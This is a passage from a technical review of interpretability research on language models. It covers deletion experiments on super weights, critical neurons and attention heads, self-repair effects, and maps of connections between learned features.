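*BERT Busters* reported such collapses as early as 2021. It looked for coordinates whose scaling factor and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of a model's layers, then set those parameters to zero throughout the model. BERT-base has two such coordinates, which account for 48 of its 110 million parameters (0.00004%). Deleting both raised the model's prediction loss from 2.30 to 4.53, whereas deleting random pairs of coordinates gave an average loss of 2.31 over 1,000 draws. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, the loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85, which means perplexity rose from about 7 to about 2,600.

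The damage depended partly on the size of the deleted parameters and partly on the same coordinate being extreme in layer after layer. Deleting the 24 largest scaling factors in BERT-base, wherever they occurred, along with their biases, raised the loss only to 2.74. Deleting the 24 pairs with the largest biases instead raised it to 3.42.

The timing of the deletion mattered even more. The team also trained BERT-base further on nine language tests, a step known as fine-tuning. Deleting the two coordinates after fine-tuning lowered scores by 8.6 to 44.1 points, depending on the test, while deleting them beforehand lowered scores by 0.7 to 2.9 points. The model could therefore do nearly as well without these coordinates if it was fine-tuned after they were removed. This means a deletion experiment shows which units are necessary to one trained model in its current state.

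Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the deletions over five fine-tuning runs. Deleting the two coordinates lowered accuracy on a test of logical inference between sentences from 84.5% to 58.4%, while deleting random pairs again made no difference. In BERT-base, the size of the values in both coordinates correlates with how often the token appeared in the training data, and this correlation is much weaker for random coordinates. Without the two coordinates, BERT predicts common tokens more often and rare ones less often, and some attention heads stop concentrating on punctuation and on the special tokens that mark where a text begins and ends.

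Unlike massive activations, then, these coordinates carry some information about the input. Zeroing them removes both that information and their average value, and the damage alone does not show which loss mattered. The layer-by-layer results are mixed. One coordinate tracks frequency best in the middle layers, where deleting it also does the most harm. The other tracks frequency best in the early layers, but deleting it does the most harm near the end, which is hard to explain if the harm comes from losing frequency information.

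To test whether token frequency was the cause, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting point. The first saw a separator token after every sentence, and the second only after every 256 tokens. The third saw text in which random rare tokens had replaced many of the common ones. Deleting the coordinate whose removal did the most damage lowered accuracy by 12.7 points in the first model, 31.8 in the second and 2.4 in the third. The third result supports the frequency explanation, although Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the tokens also made the model worse overall. The second result is evidence against it, because deleting the outlier did more damage even though the most frequent special token was about ten times rarer. They suggest that this model relied more on its outlier because it had only one.

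They count a coordinate as an outlier only if deleting it reduces accuracy by at least five times the usual amount. Deleting an outlier is therefore damaging by definition, and a coordinate can be extreme in size without qualifying.

### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to single parameters, which they call super weights. In Llama-7B, the predecessor of LLaMA2-7B, setting one super weight, out of seven billion parameters, to zero raised perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211 and cut average accuracy on seven tasks from 70.1% to 35.1%. Deleting the 7,000 largest other weights, some larger than the super weight, raised perplexity only to 6.08.

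Yu and colleagues search for super weights by running a single prompt through the model. A feed-forward layer's output yₖ at coordinate k is a sum over neurons of activation nᵢ times output weight Dₖᵢ. If one neuron's activation and its weight both far exceed the others, then yₖ ≈ Dₖᵢnᵢ. They therefore look for a layer where both the neuron activations and the output have a spike. The positions of the two spikes give i and k, which identify the weight Dₖᵢ. They delete that weight and repeat the search until the largest spikes have mostly gone. Most models had between one and three super weights, and no model had more than six.

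The super weight of LLaMA2-7B writes to coordinate 2533 in the second layer, and that of LLaMA2-13B writes to coordinate 4743 in the fourth. Sun, Chen and colleagues had found massive activations in the same coordinates, first appearing in the same layers. A super weight is therefore one of the abnormally large output weights that create a massive activation, and deleting it indirectly removes much of that activation (75% in Llama-7B).

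Yu and colleagues restored the spike by hand, but this only partly repaired the model, recovering about 42% of the lost accuracy. The true figure may be lower, because two of the seven scores after the repair match the intact model's to the second decimal, which may be a copying error. On the other five tasks, the recovery is 31%. Perplexity fell only to 721. The super weight also affects its coordinate at every other token, so part of the damage probably comes from those tokens.

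After the deletion, the model's predictions shift toward function words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B assigns 81.4% probability to "cold", whereas the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress such words. But the shift is weak evidence of a specific function, because a model that can no longer use the context will tend to fall back on the most common tokens, whatever the cause. BERT did the same without its outlier coordinates.

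### Critical neurons

A single weight is not always enough. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of "critical neurons" in 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Their search has two stages. They first feed the model a 30-token text, add strong random noise to the token vectors 100 times, and rank all units by how much their activations change on average. They then zero the top unit, the top two, the top three and so on, until perplexity is at least ten times its original value. The sets they found had between 3 and 45 members. These examples, measured on text that they had not used in the search, show how much the damage varies:

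| Model | Neurons zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

Llama-3.2-1B, which has four critical neurons and a normal perplexity of 17.9, collapses abruptly when the last of them is removed. Zeroing any one of the four raises perplexity to between 18.1 and 18.5, and zeroing any three raises it to between 22.7 and 24.9. Zeroing all four raises it to 1.6 million, so the neurons evidently compensate for one another when only some are removed. The search rule guarantees that the last neuron takes perplexity past the tenfold threshold, but not that the increase is this large.

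It is less clear what Qin and colleagues count as a neuron. They zero activations, and most of the critical ones are in down_proj, the output matrix of a feed-forward layer. Neurons in the usual sense are the inputs to that matrix, and its outputs are values that the layer adds to coordinates of the residual stream. They also count more than 1.1 billion neurons in Qwen2.5-72B, which has only about 2.4 million in the usual sense (80 layers of 29,568 feed-forward neurons).

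If the critical units are outputs of the matrix, they may be the same thing as massive activations. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The ranking uses absolute changes, which favors units with huge values. For example, a 0.1% change in a spike of 2,000 outranks a tenfold increase in an ordinary value of 0.2. The critical units are mostly in early and late feed-forward layers, where spikes appear and disappear. They are the same for every text of more than about ten tokens, and they stay the same after fine-tuning. The explanation would also account for why the model collapses only when the units are deleted together, because a single remaining spike still outweighs all the ordinary coordinates after normalization.

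Qin and colleagues rescaled the activations rather than replacing them with averages. In Llama-3.3-70B, halving the seven critical activations raised perplexity from 5.54 to 6.09, multiplying them by −5 raised it to 189, and zeroing them raised it to 3.9 million. Multiplying by −5 moves the values six times as far from normal as zeroing does, yet it does far less harm. If these units carried finely graded information, we would expect the larger change to do more damage, so having some large value seems to matter more than which value it is.

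Qin and colleagues also ranked units by activation size and zeroed up to 1,000 of them in three models of about 70 billion parameters. Perplexity rose only modestly, which counts against the identification because such a ranking should put massive activations first. The ranking may have covered other components or averaged differently over tokens.

Qin and colleagues also believe they have ruled out "scale outliers", because the collapse is the same in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic. This result rules out rounding errors but not large values. In a second check, they found exactly zero change in "RMSNorm values" in every layer. If these values were the sizes of the residual vectors, the result would be strong evidence against massive activations. But a deletion that wrecks the output is very unlikely to leave all those sizes unchanged, so they may have measured something that cannot change,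 such as the learned gains. The critical neurons are probably massive activations or the units that write them. Their code is public, so comparing the coordinates of the critical neurons with those of the massive activations would settle the question.

### Do all models have such weights?

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) reported in July that the super-weight effect "does not universally apply to all LLMs". They repeated the deletions in ten models and confirmed the original finding in half of them. In these five models, they zeroed weights from the published list, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-1B raised perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951 and lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, from 60.6% to 27.0%.

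They also checked whether the spikes depend on the prompt, since Yu and colleagues had used only one. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples, and the next most consistent position did so in 63%. The published list has only two super weights for this model, so a weight that reliably produces a spike is not necessarily critical.

In the other five models, zeroing two weights had no measurable effect, but Subramanian and colleagues had chosen those weights by magnitude, not by looking for activation spikes. The difference in results could therefore come from either the models or the selection method. Yu and colleagues had already found that the largest weights are mostly harmless to delete. In their appendix, Subramanian and colleagues limit their conclusion to magnitude-based selection, but their abstract omits this qualification.

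Three of the five "unaffected" models were also in the critical-neuron study, in two cases as instruction-tuned versions. They turn out to be fragile:

| Model | Perplexity, two largest weights zeroed | Perplexity, critical neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.96 → 11.96 | 17.74 → 1.58 million (4 neurons) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.51 → 9.51 | 13.36 → 379,000 (4 neurons) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.21 → 12.21 | 12.37 → 401 (11 neurons) |

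A fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, is closely related to Llama-3-8B, which collapses without its listed super weights. Qin and colleagues found that the same neurons are critical in the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3. Deleting the weights at the Llama-3-8B coordinates in Llama-3.1-8B would be an easy test, and would probably make it collapse too.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, found another way to break Llama-3.2-3B. They score each weight θ by

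−θ · ∂ℓ/∂θ

where ℓ is the loss. This is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise if θ became zero. Zeroing about 1,500 of the highest-scoring weights, or one in two million, brought accuracy close to zero on most of their coding, mathematics and commonsense tests. The same number of weights chosen by size alone or by gradient alone did much less damage. Curiously, zeroing the lowest-scoring weights also caused a collapse, although for these the estimate predicts that the loss should fall. The score seems to find sensitive weights without predicting what happens when many of them go at once. Most of the chosen weights are in the last layers, so Datta and colleagues have probably found something other than super weights, which are usually in early layers.

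The selection method does not explain every failure, though. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) used activation spikes to pick candidate weights in several mixture-of-experts models, which, like Mixtral, contain alternative feed-forward networks called experts. All the models had spikes, but only Qwen3-MoE lost the ability to write coherent text when Wesel zeroed the candidates. Its three super weights belong to three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified as critical. Wesel suggests that routing usually spreads influence over many experts, so no single weight becomes indispensable.

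That may be right, but Wesel also reports that spikes remained after the deletions. The experiment therefore shows that the models did not need the chosen weights, but it does not show whether they needed the spikes. The evidence does not support the claim that Llama-3.2 or Qwen2.5 lack critical units. It does suggest that the number of weights one has to delete to impair a model varies a lot between models, and that in some models no single weight is critical.

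### Training only the critical weights

Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether training only "super weights", the few weights that seem to matter most, is an efficient way to adapt a model. They trained between 100 and 8,192 of these weights in OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy and froze the rest. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to about 25%, the level of guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 weights at random positions in the same matrices, accuracy rose to 64.2%, but they ran this control only once.

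The paper is inconsistent about which weights these were. The methods section describes them as the largest by magnitude, while the limitations section refers to the coordinates published by Yu and colleagues. The published list has only two entries for OLMo-1B, so it cannot account for 100 weights, let alone 8,192. Nearly all the trained weights must have been large weights that were not on the list. Training changed them by 8% on average and in some cases by 31%. A small change to a weight that multiplies a very large activation can alter the output a great deal, so the collapse may have happened because the training steps were too big for these weights. A run with a much lower learning rate would test this.

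The forum post *Superweight Surgery* zeroed one super weight in the same model, then trained a small patch of weights to repair the damage. The patch learned a new, distributed circuit rather than recreating the missing weight. As with BERT, the intact model needed the deleted component, but a model could do the same job without it.

### What a random control has to match

The harm done by random deletions depends heavily on the size of the model. Roll and colleagues zeroed random weights, between 25% and 100% of one matrix in one layer, in five models with about a billion parameters each. They had another language model check the output for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after damage to feed-forward matrices and in 56.8% after damage to attention matrices. Some of these symptoms would presumably have appeared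 in the intact models too. In a model with 7 billion parameters, deletions in a single layer produced no detectable symptoms.

In a small model, rambling after a deletion of this size therefore doesn't show that the deleted weights were special. Roll and colleagues compare attention with feed-forward damage only when the model, the layer and the share of deleted weights are the same. In these matched comparisons, the two types of damage differ only slightly in the number of symptoms but more clearly in the kind, with feed-forward damage producing vaguer and more repetitive text. Replacing the weights with their averages gave similar results to zeroing them. These findings don't cast doubt on the super-weight results, because the random deletions removed hundreds of thousands of weights or more, rather than a single weight.

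A single random draw can also be misleading. Qin and colleagues zeroed 1,000 random units in the input side of the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.2-1B, and repeated this 100 times. Perplexity averaged 113, with a standard deviation of 191, against 17.9 for the intact model. Perplexity cannot fall below 1, so a spread that wide means most draws did modest harm and a few did a great deal. The effect of a targeted deletion should therefore be compared with the whole range of random outcomes, as in the 1,000 draws for BERT, rather than with one draw or an average.

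Zeroing equal numbers of units may still disturb the model by very different amounts. Sun, Chen and colleagues compared zeroing massive activations with zeroing an equal number of median-sized ones. Zeroing the median-sized ones did not reduce performance. At the first token of LLaMA2-7B, zeroing two massive activations moves the token's vector by a distance of about 3,000, while zeroing two values of 0.2 moves it by about 0.3. It is not surprising that the model tolerates a change ten thousand times smaller. A stricter control would move the vector by 3,000 in a random direction. That might well do comparable harm, because it would swamp the token's other content after normalization.

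Yu and colleagues' deletion of 7,000 other large weights comes closer to a size-matched control, and it shows that a weight's size does not explain the collapse caused by deleting the super weight. But this control does not match the activations that the weights multiply. The super weight is unusual because it multiplies one of the largest activations in its layer, so a fully matched control would delete other weights that change the residual stream by the same amount.

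## Deletion experiments on attention heads, and how models compensate

An attention head is a far larger unit than a single weight or coordinate. Each head in LLaMA2-7B has about two million weights, and the model has 1,024 heads, few enough that researchers can delete each one in turn and rank them by the damage. These rankings can mislead, because later parts of a model often compensate for some of the loss.

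### Early pruning studies

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) deleted attention heads by setting their outputs to zero in two models, an English-to-French translation model and a BERT-base model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Of the 96 heads that process the source sentence in the translation model, only eight made a statistically significant difference when deleted alone, and four of those deletions improved the translations. In most layers, the researchers could delete all the heads but one without much loss. The main exception was the last of the layers that pass information from the source sentence to the translation. Keeping only that layer's best head lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, by 13.56 points from 36.05.

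These results concern one head or one layer at a time. The team also deleted heads from across the whole network together, starting with those whose outputs had the least influence on the loss. Performance dropped sharply once they had removed more than about 20% of the translation model's heads, or 40% of BERT's. So the models could do without most heads individually, but not without all of those heads at once.

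Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed a much larger share of heads in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. They multiplied each head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1, called a gate, and continued training an English-to-Russian model with a penalty on nonzero gates. The model kept only 10 of the 48 heads that process the source sentence and lost 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, keeping 4 of the 48 lowered the score by no more than 0.25 BLEU. The heads that remained longest had recognizable functions, such as attending to the neighboring word or linking a verb to its subject.

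But this experiment did not test deletion alone, because the remaining heads could adapt during the extra training, and some began to track syntax as well as position. When Michel and colleagues kept only 20% of the corresponding heads and did not retrain, BLEU fell from 36 to around 30. The comparison is rough because the models and languages differ, but it suggests that retraining accounts for much of Voita and colleagues' success. Similarly, BERT could do without its outlier coordinates only if it was fine-tuned after their removal.

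All these models are small and old, with at most a few hundred million parameters, but there is some theoretical reason to expect spare heads more generally. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyzes a simplified attention model trained on data with a known number of hidden features. With a modified softmax, the model needed only about one head per feature, and the rest could be removed without much loss.

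### Induction heads

Later researchers looked for heads with a particular function and deleted them. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that came next. For example, if "Harry Potter" appears early in a text, the head raises the score of "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that these heads are the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in its prompt. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) supported this view in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, where disabling the top few percent of induction heads lowered performance.

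Yin and Steinhardt disagree in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, they compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. To score each head for induction, they gave the model 50 random tokens twice in a row and measured how strongly the head attended to the right token in the first copy. To score it as a function-vector head, they scrambled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced the head's output with its average over unscrambled prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

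They then replaced between 1% and 20% of heads with their average outputs and tested the models on 19 tasks, each with ten examples in the prompt. Deleting induction heads hurt performance more than deleting random heads, as earlier work had found. However, the top 2% of heads on one score typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other, so the deletions had removed some heads that served both functions. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, deleting induction heads hurt performance about as little as deleting random ones in models with more than a billion parameters. Deleting function-vector heads still greatly hurt performance when they kept the top induction heads.

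Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides measured different things. The 2022 paper compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more in all but their smallest models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three newer models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), deleting all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting artificial token sequences, while deleting as many random heads did little. Induction heads are thus hubs for continuing a pattern, but apparently not for learning a task from examples.

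### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy facts out of long texts. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model a question whose answer was only in the needle. A head counts as copying a token if the token it attends to most is in the needle and matches the token the model is writing. The head's score on each test is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Its retrieval score is the average over about 600 tests.

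In models from four families, only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and between 45% and 73% scored zero. Deleting the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, brought every tested model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100. Deleting 50 random heads did far less harm. Without their retrieval heads, models wrote fluent but invented answers. Mistral-7B did about as well as before on exam and arithmetic questions when it answered directly, but much worse when it wrote out its reasoning first, presumably because it then had to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps.

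Newer models also have such heads. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B to count records scattered through a text of about 10,000 tokens. They picked the heads using one set of prompts and deleted them on another, only at the token where the model gives its answer. Deleting 32 heads in the Qwen model, about 3% of the total, changed its count by an average of 54.5% of the true number, and deleting six heads in the Gemma model changed its count by 24.7%. Deleting random heads from the same layers changed the counts by only 4.0% and 6.0%, respectively. This is a stronger control than deleting random heads from anywhere in the model, because a head's layer affects how much deleting it can disrupt the model.

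But which heads count as retrieval heads depends on the score. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) ranked the heads of Llama-3.1-8B by how strongly they attend from the question to the relevant passage. Only 8 of its top 32 heads were also in the top 32 by Wu and colleagues' copying score, although that is more than the one head that two random sets would share on average. Deleting the new set made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while deleting the old set did much less damage. The copying score may miss heads that help to find the right passage without copying from it. The set of heads also changes with context length. In the vision-language models of *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), only 71% of the text retrieval heads found with 8,000-token inputs were also found with 128,000-token inputs.

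### Heads that several tasks share

Any task that requires copying from a long text uses retrieval heads, so they are candidates for hubs in the sense of units that many tasks use. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested directly whether two tasks use the same heads in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. In one task, the model completes sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". In the other, it reads a list of colored objects and gives the color of one of them.

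Merullo and colleagues scored heads by path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a similar prompt that has a different answer, and let the change affect the rest of the model only along a chosen route. They then measured how much the right answer's lead shrank. They started with the heads that act directly on the output and worked backward to the heads that feed those. Taking the top 2% at each stage gave 32 heads across the two tasks, or 8% of the model's heads. Both tasks used 25 of them, the name task alone used 4, and the color task alone used 3. Random sets of 29 and 28 heads would have about two in common.

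The random-head control in this experiment covers only the three heads specific to the color task. Stopping them from attending to the question lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, close to the one-in-three chance of guessing correctly, while doing the same to three random heads from the same layers had no effect. The evidence for the 25 shared heads comes mainly from the patching scores. Merullo and colleagues also made the four heads specific to the name task work in the color task as they do in the name task, which raised accuracy to 93.7%. This suggests that the two tasks share components, although the team had picked them because both seemed to require copying from a list.

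Evidence from a wider range of tasks is mixed. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models with two to four billion parameters. For each task, they identified the heads and whole feed-forward layers that mattered most across examples. Deleting these usually did more harm than deleting the same number of random components of the same type. But deleting the components identified for a different task did nearly as much harm, with an average difference of 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how they estimated importance. This overlap is only limited evidence for shared hubs, because the shared components in the model they examined most closely were mostly feed-forward layers, each with thousands of neurons. The few shared heads had general-purpose roles. When they repeated the analysis with single neurons, the important ones were mostly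 specific to one task or to closely related tasks.

In *Weight Patching* (2026), six instruction-following tasks shared almost none of their top-ranked heads in Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that about 1.4% of the heads in OLMo3 32B were important for reciting every kind of memorized text tested, though the overlap between kinds shrank as models grew. Most models probably have a small set of widely used heads and a larger number that matter for only one kind of task.

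### The Hydra effect

All these deletions measure what a model loses after its other parts have responded. Suppose a head adds 2 units to the score of the right answer, and deleting it causes a later head that had been contributing nothing to add 1.5. The score then falls by only 0.5, a quarter of the first head's contribution.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that a language model with seven billion parameters partly compensates when an attention layer is deleted. If a layer adds 2 units to an answer's score but deleting it lowers the score by only 0.5, they call the 2 units the direct effect and the 0.5 the total effect. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete played. To delete an attention layer, they replaced its output with its output on other prompts, then measured the direct effect of every later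 layer again. In one example, they deleted attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For deletions in the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for single heads on ordinary text in several model families, but it varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original contribution, so that the model did better without the head. Part of it comes from normalization. Deleting a head usually makes the final residual vector shorter, and dividing by a smaller length then enlarges everything else. If S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the deletion, L is the original score and ΔD is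 the change in the head's direct effect, then the score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · L + (S/S′) · ΔD

With L = 15, ΔD = −0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, this gives 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the loss disappears without any change in the other components. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for about 30% of self-repair.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared block deletions in an image model with disturbances of equal size that were unrelated to what the deleted block had computed. The model's compensation depended on the content of the block rather than on the size of the disturbance.

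### Backup or counterweight?

A later head can also reduce the measured loss from deleting the first head if it opposes that head in the intact model. With the first head gone, the later head has less to oppose, so it subtracts less from the answer's score. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), two heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the score of names already in the prompt accounted for 39% of the self-repair after three heads that raise it were deleted. The table compares the answer's score in the earlier example with its score if the later head normally subtracts 1.5.

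| Heads deleted | Score with a backup head | Score with a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| First | 1.5 | 0 |
| Later | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the first head lowers the score by 0.5 whether the later head is a backup or a counterweight, so this experiment alone cannot distinguish the two. Deleting the later head can, because the score stays the same if that head is a backup and rises if it is a counterweight. If the later head is a backup, the first head normally supplies the whole score of 2. If it is a counterweight, the two heads together supply only 0.5, and the model has no spare.

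Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally happens because units that counteract a signal stop doing so when the signal is removed. In each of four models with seven to nine billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that account for more than half of the model's output on whether a statement is true. They varied the signal in these neurons gradually and measured how later units responded. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, 52 of them in the opposite direction. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task did the same. A backup that switches on when the signal disappears would have shown a jump instead.

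This is good evidence against a switch, but weaker evidence that every compensating unit is a counterweight. Let λ be the strength of the signal, 1 in the intact model and 0 when the signal is gone. The backup head in the example could contribute 1.5 − 1.5λ, and the counterweight −1.5λ. Both are straight lines with the same slope, so they differ in whether the later unit is neutral or opposes the answer when λ is 1. Ahmad and colleagues feature units that did oppose the answer, but they tested a single true-or-false task and chose units whose outputs favor or suppress words related to truth. Backup heads and counterweights may well both exist.

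### Rankings by damage

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of the damage to attention heads a model can compensate for. In Pythia-410M, they coarsely rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads. The heads' direct contribution to the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by 1.70 units, but the lead itself fell by only 0.54. They also deleted retrieval heads in Pythia models of different sizes, removing about the same contribution each time. In another test, they held selected later heads at their normal outputs to stop those heads from compensating.

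| Model | Contribution removed | Loss when later heads respond | Loss when selected later heads cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the two smallest models, the right name's lead grew slightly after the deletion, so ranking heads by the damage their deletion causes would miss heads that had been contributing 0.8 units to that lead. In the largest model, the lead fell by about two thirds of the removed contribution. One reason is that the counterweights are weaker there, subtracting 0.2 units in the intact model compared with 1.1 in the smallest. Heads that contribute equally could therefore look like hubs in a large model and dispensable in a small one. The experiment covers only one task, though, and 12 billion parameters is modest by current standards.

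Compensation can also reverse the order of heads within a model when they are ranked by the effect of deleting them. In the worked example, the first head supplies 2 units, but deleting it causes a drop of only 0.5. A head that supplies 0.8 units and has no backup would rank above it, because deleting that head would cause a drop of the full 0.8.

Damage can also exaggerate a head's normal role. If a researcher deletes the first head and then searches for the next most important one, deleting the backup now causes a loss of 1.5, and a head that did nothing in the intact model looks like a hub. The same can happen in any search that removes components one after another and remeasures the damage after each removal. Deletion also creates unfamiliar inputs, and the harm they do can inflate the loss. Counterweights rank lowest because deleting them improves the score, even though they may strongly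 affect every answer.

Deleting heads in groups gets around compensation only if the group includes the backup heads that would take over. A small drop in performance after deleting a model's top 1% of heads shows that the model can function without them, but they may still do most of the computation when present. To find out, a researcher also has to measure what the heads contribute in the intact model, or hold the later heads at their normal outputs during the deletion.

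## Maps of connections between learned features

Deletion experiments rank units by the damage their removal causes, but they reveal little about which units work together. To find out, several researchers have mapped the connections between a model's learned features. A hub on such a map is a feature with many connections, and what that means depends on how the researchers define a connection.

### Three kinds of edge

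A co-activation edge links two features that tend to be active together. A researcher runs text through the model, records which features are active at each token, and links the pairs whose overlap exceeds some threshold. Two features may overlap because one activates the other, because an earlier feature activates both, or because both respond to the same kind of text, such as Python code. A high-degree node on this kind of map is often active alongside many other features, but it may have no effect on any of them.

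An attribution edge is an estimate of how much one feature contributes to another on a given prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced a model's feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder and froze the attention patterns and normalization factors at the values they had on that prompt. A feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and the contribution of a source s to a target t is

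A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the sum over all linear paths from the directions s writes in to the direction t reads from. If a(s) is 4 and w(s→t) is 0.5, s contributes 2 to t's input. A node with many outgoing edges supplies input to many later features on that prompt, and a node with many incoming edges receives input from many earlier ones.

An intervention edge records an effect measured by deleting a feature s and running the model again. The researcher links s to every later feature whose activation changes by more than a threshold. The result can differ from the attribution even when the attribution is right. Suppose t has a total input of 3, of which s contributes 2, and t is active only if its input exceeds 1.5. Deleting s leaves an input of 1, so t drops from 3 to 0, which is more than the 2 that s contributed. Other features might also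 compensate for the loss of s, as later attention heads often do, and then t would barely change. A high-degree node on an intervention map is a feature whose removal changes the activations of many others, though the model's final output may change little.

Attribution takes less computation than intervention, and it predicts the results of deletion fairly well. Ameisen and colleagues summed the influence of one feature on another over all paths through the graph and found a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first feature. Changes to their replacement model had reasonably similar effects to changes to the original model one layer later, but the agreement got much worse over many layers.

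Neuroscientists make a similar distinction between functional connectivity (correlated activity) and effective connectivity (influence). They call the wiring itself structural connectivity. *A Path Already Walked* (2026) applies these terms to transformers and argues that a borrowed network measure is useful only if the researcher first specifies the graph and the random networks to compare it with.

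The closest equivalent of wiring is a set of weights that Ameisen and colleagues calculated from the transcoder alone, without any prompt. Each weight measures how well the direction one feature writes in matches the direction another reads from. But millions of features share the residual stream, so almost every pair has a nonzero weight. A pair can have a large weight even if the two features are never active together, in which case the connection has no effect.

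### A co-activation map of Gemma 3

In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin mapped two small versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They used skip transcoders (transcoders with an added linear path from input to output) to get 16,384 features for each feed-forward layer. They recorded the features' activations on a million tokens of educational web text and built a separate co-activation network for each layer.

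Deng and Jin report that both models reproduce four properties of the cerebral cortex, with similar values. The networks are small-world, with tight local clusters and short paths between any two nodes. They divide into communities, they have scale-free hubs, and their structural and functional connections differ. Deng and Jin could interpret the hub features and the communities, and arranged them in a hierarchy that runs from tokenization through syntax and semantics to morphology, the forms that words take. Tokenization and syntax are relevant to nearly all text, so it makes sense that features representing them are active alongside many others.

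"Connectome" is a strong word for these networks, however, because a connectome is a wiring diagram and features in the same layer have no direct connections. The transcoder computes them all in parallel from the same input, so none can influence another within a single pass. Every edge in a single-layer network must therefore come from something upstream that the two features share. Deng and Jin also measured the coupling between layers, which passes through phases they call directed, broadcast and focused. Features in different layers can affect one another, but coupled activity alone would not prove that they do. Deng and Jin also found that structural and functional connections differ, which is another reason not to assume that a hub of co-activation is also a hub in the wiring.

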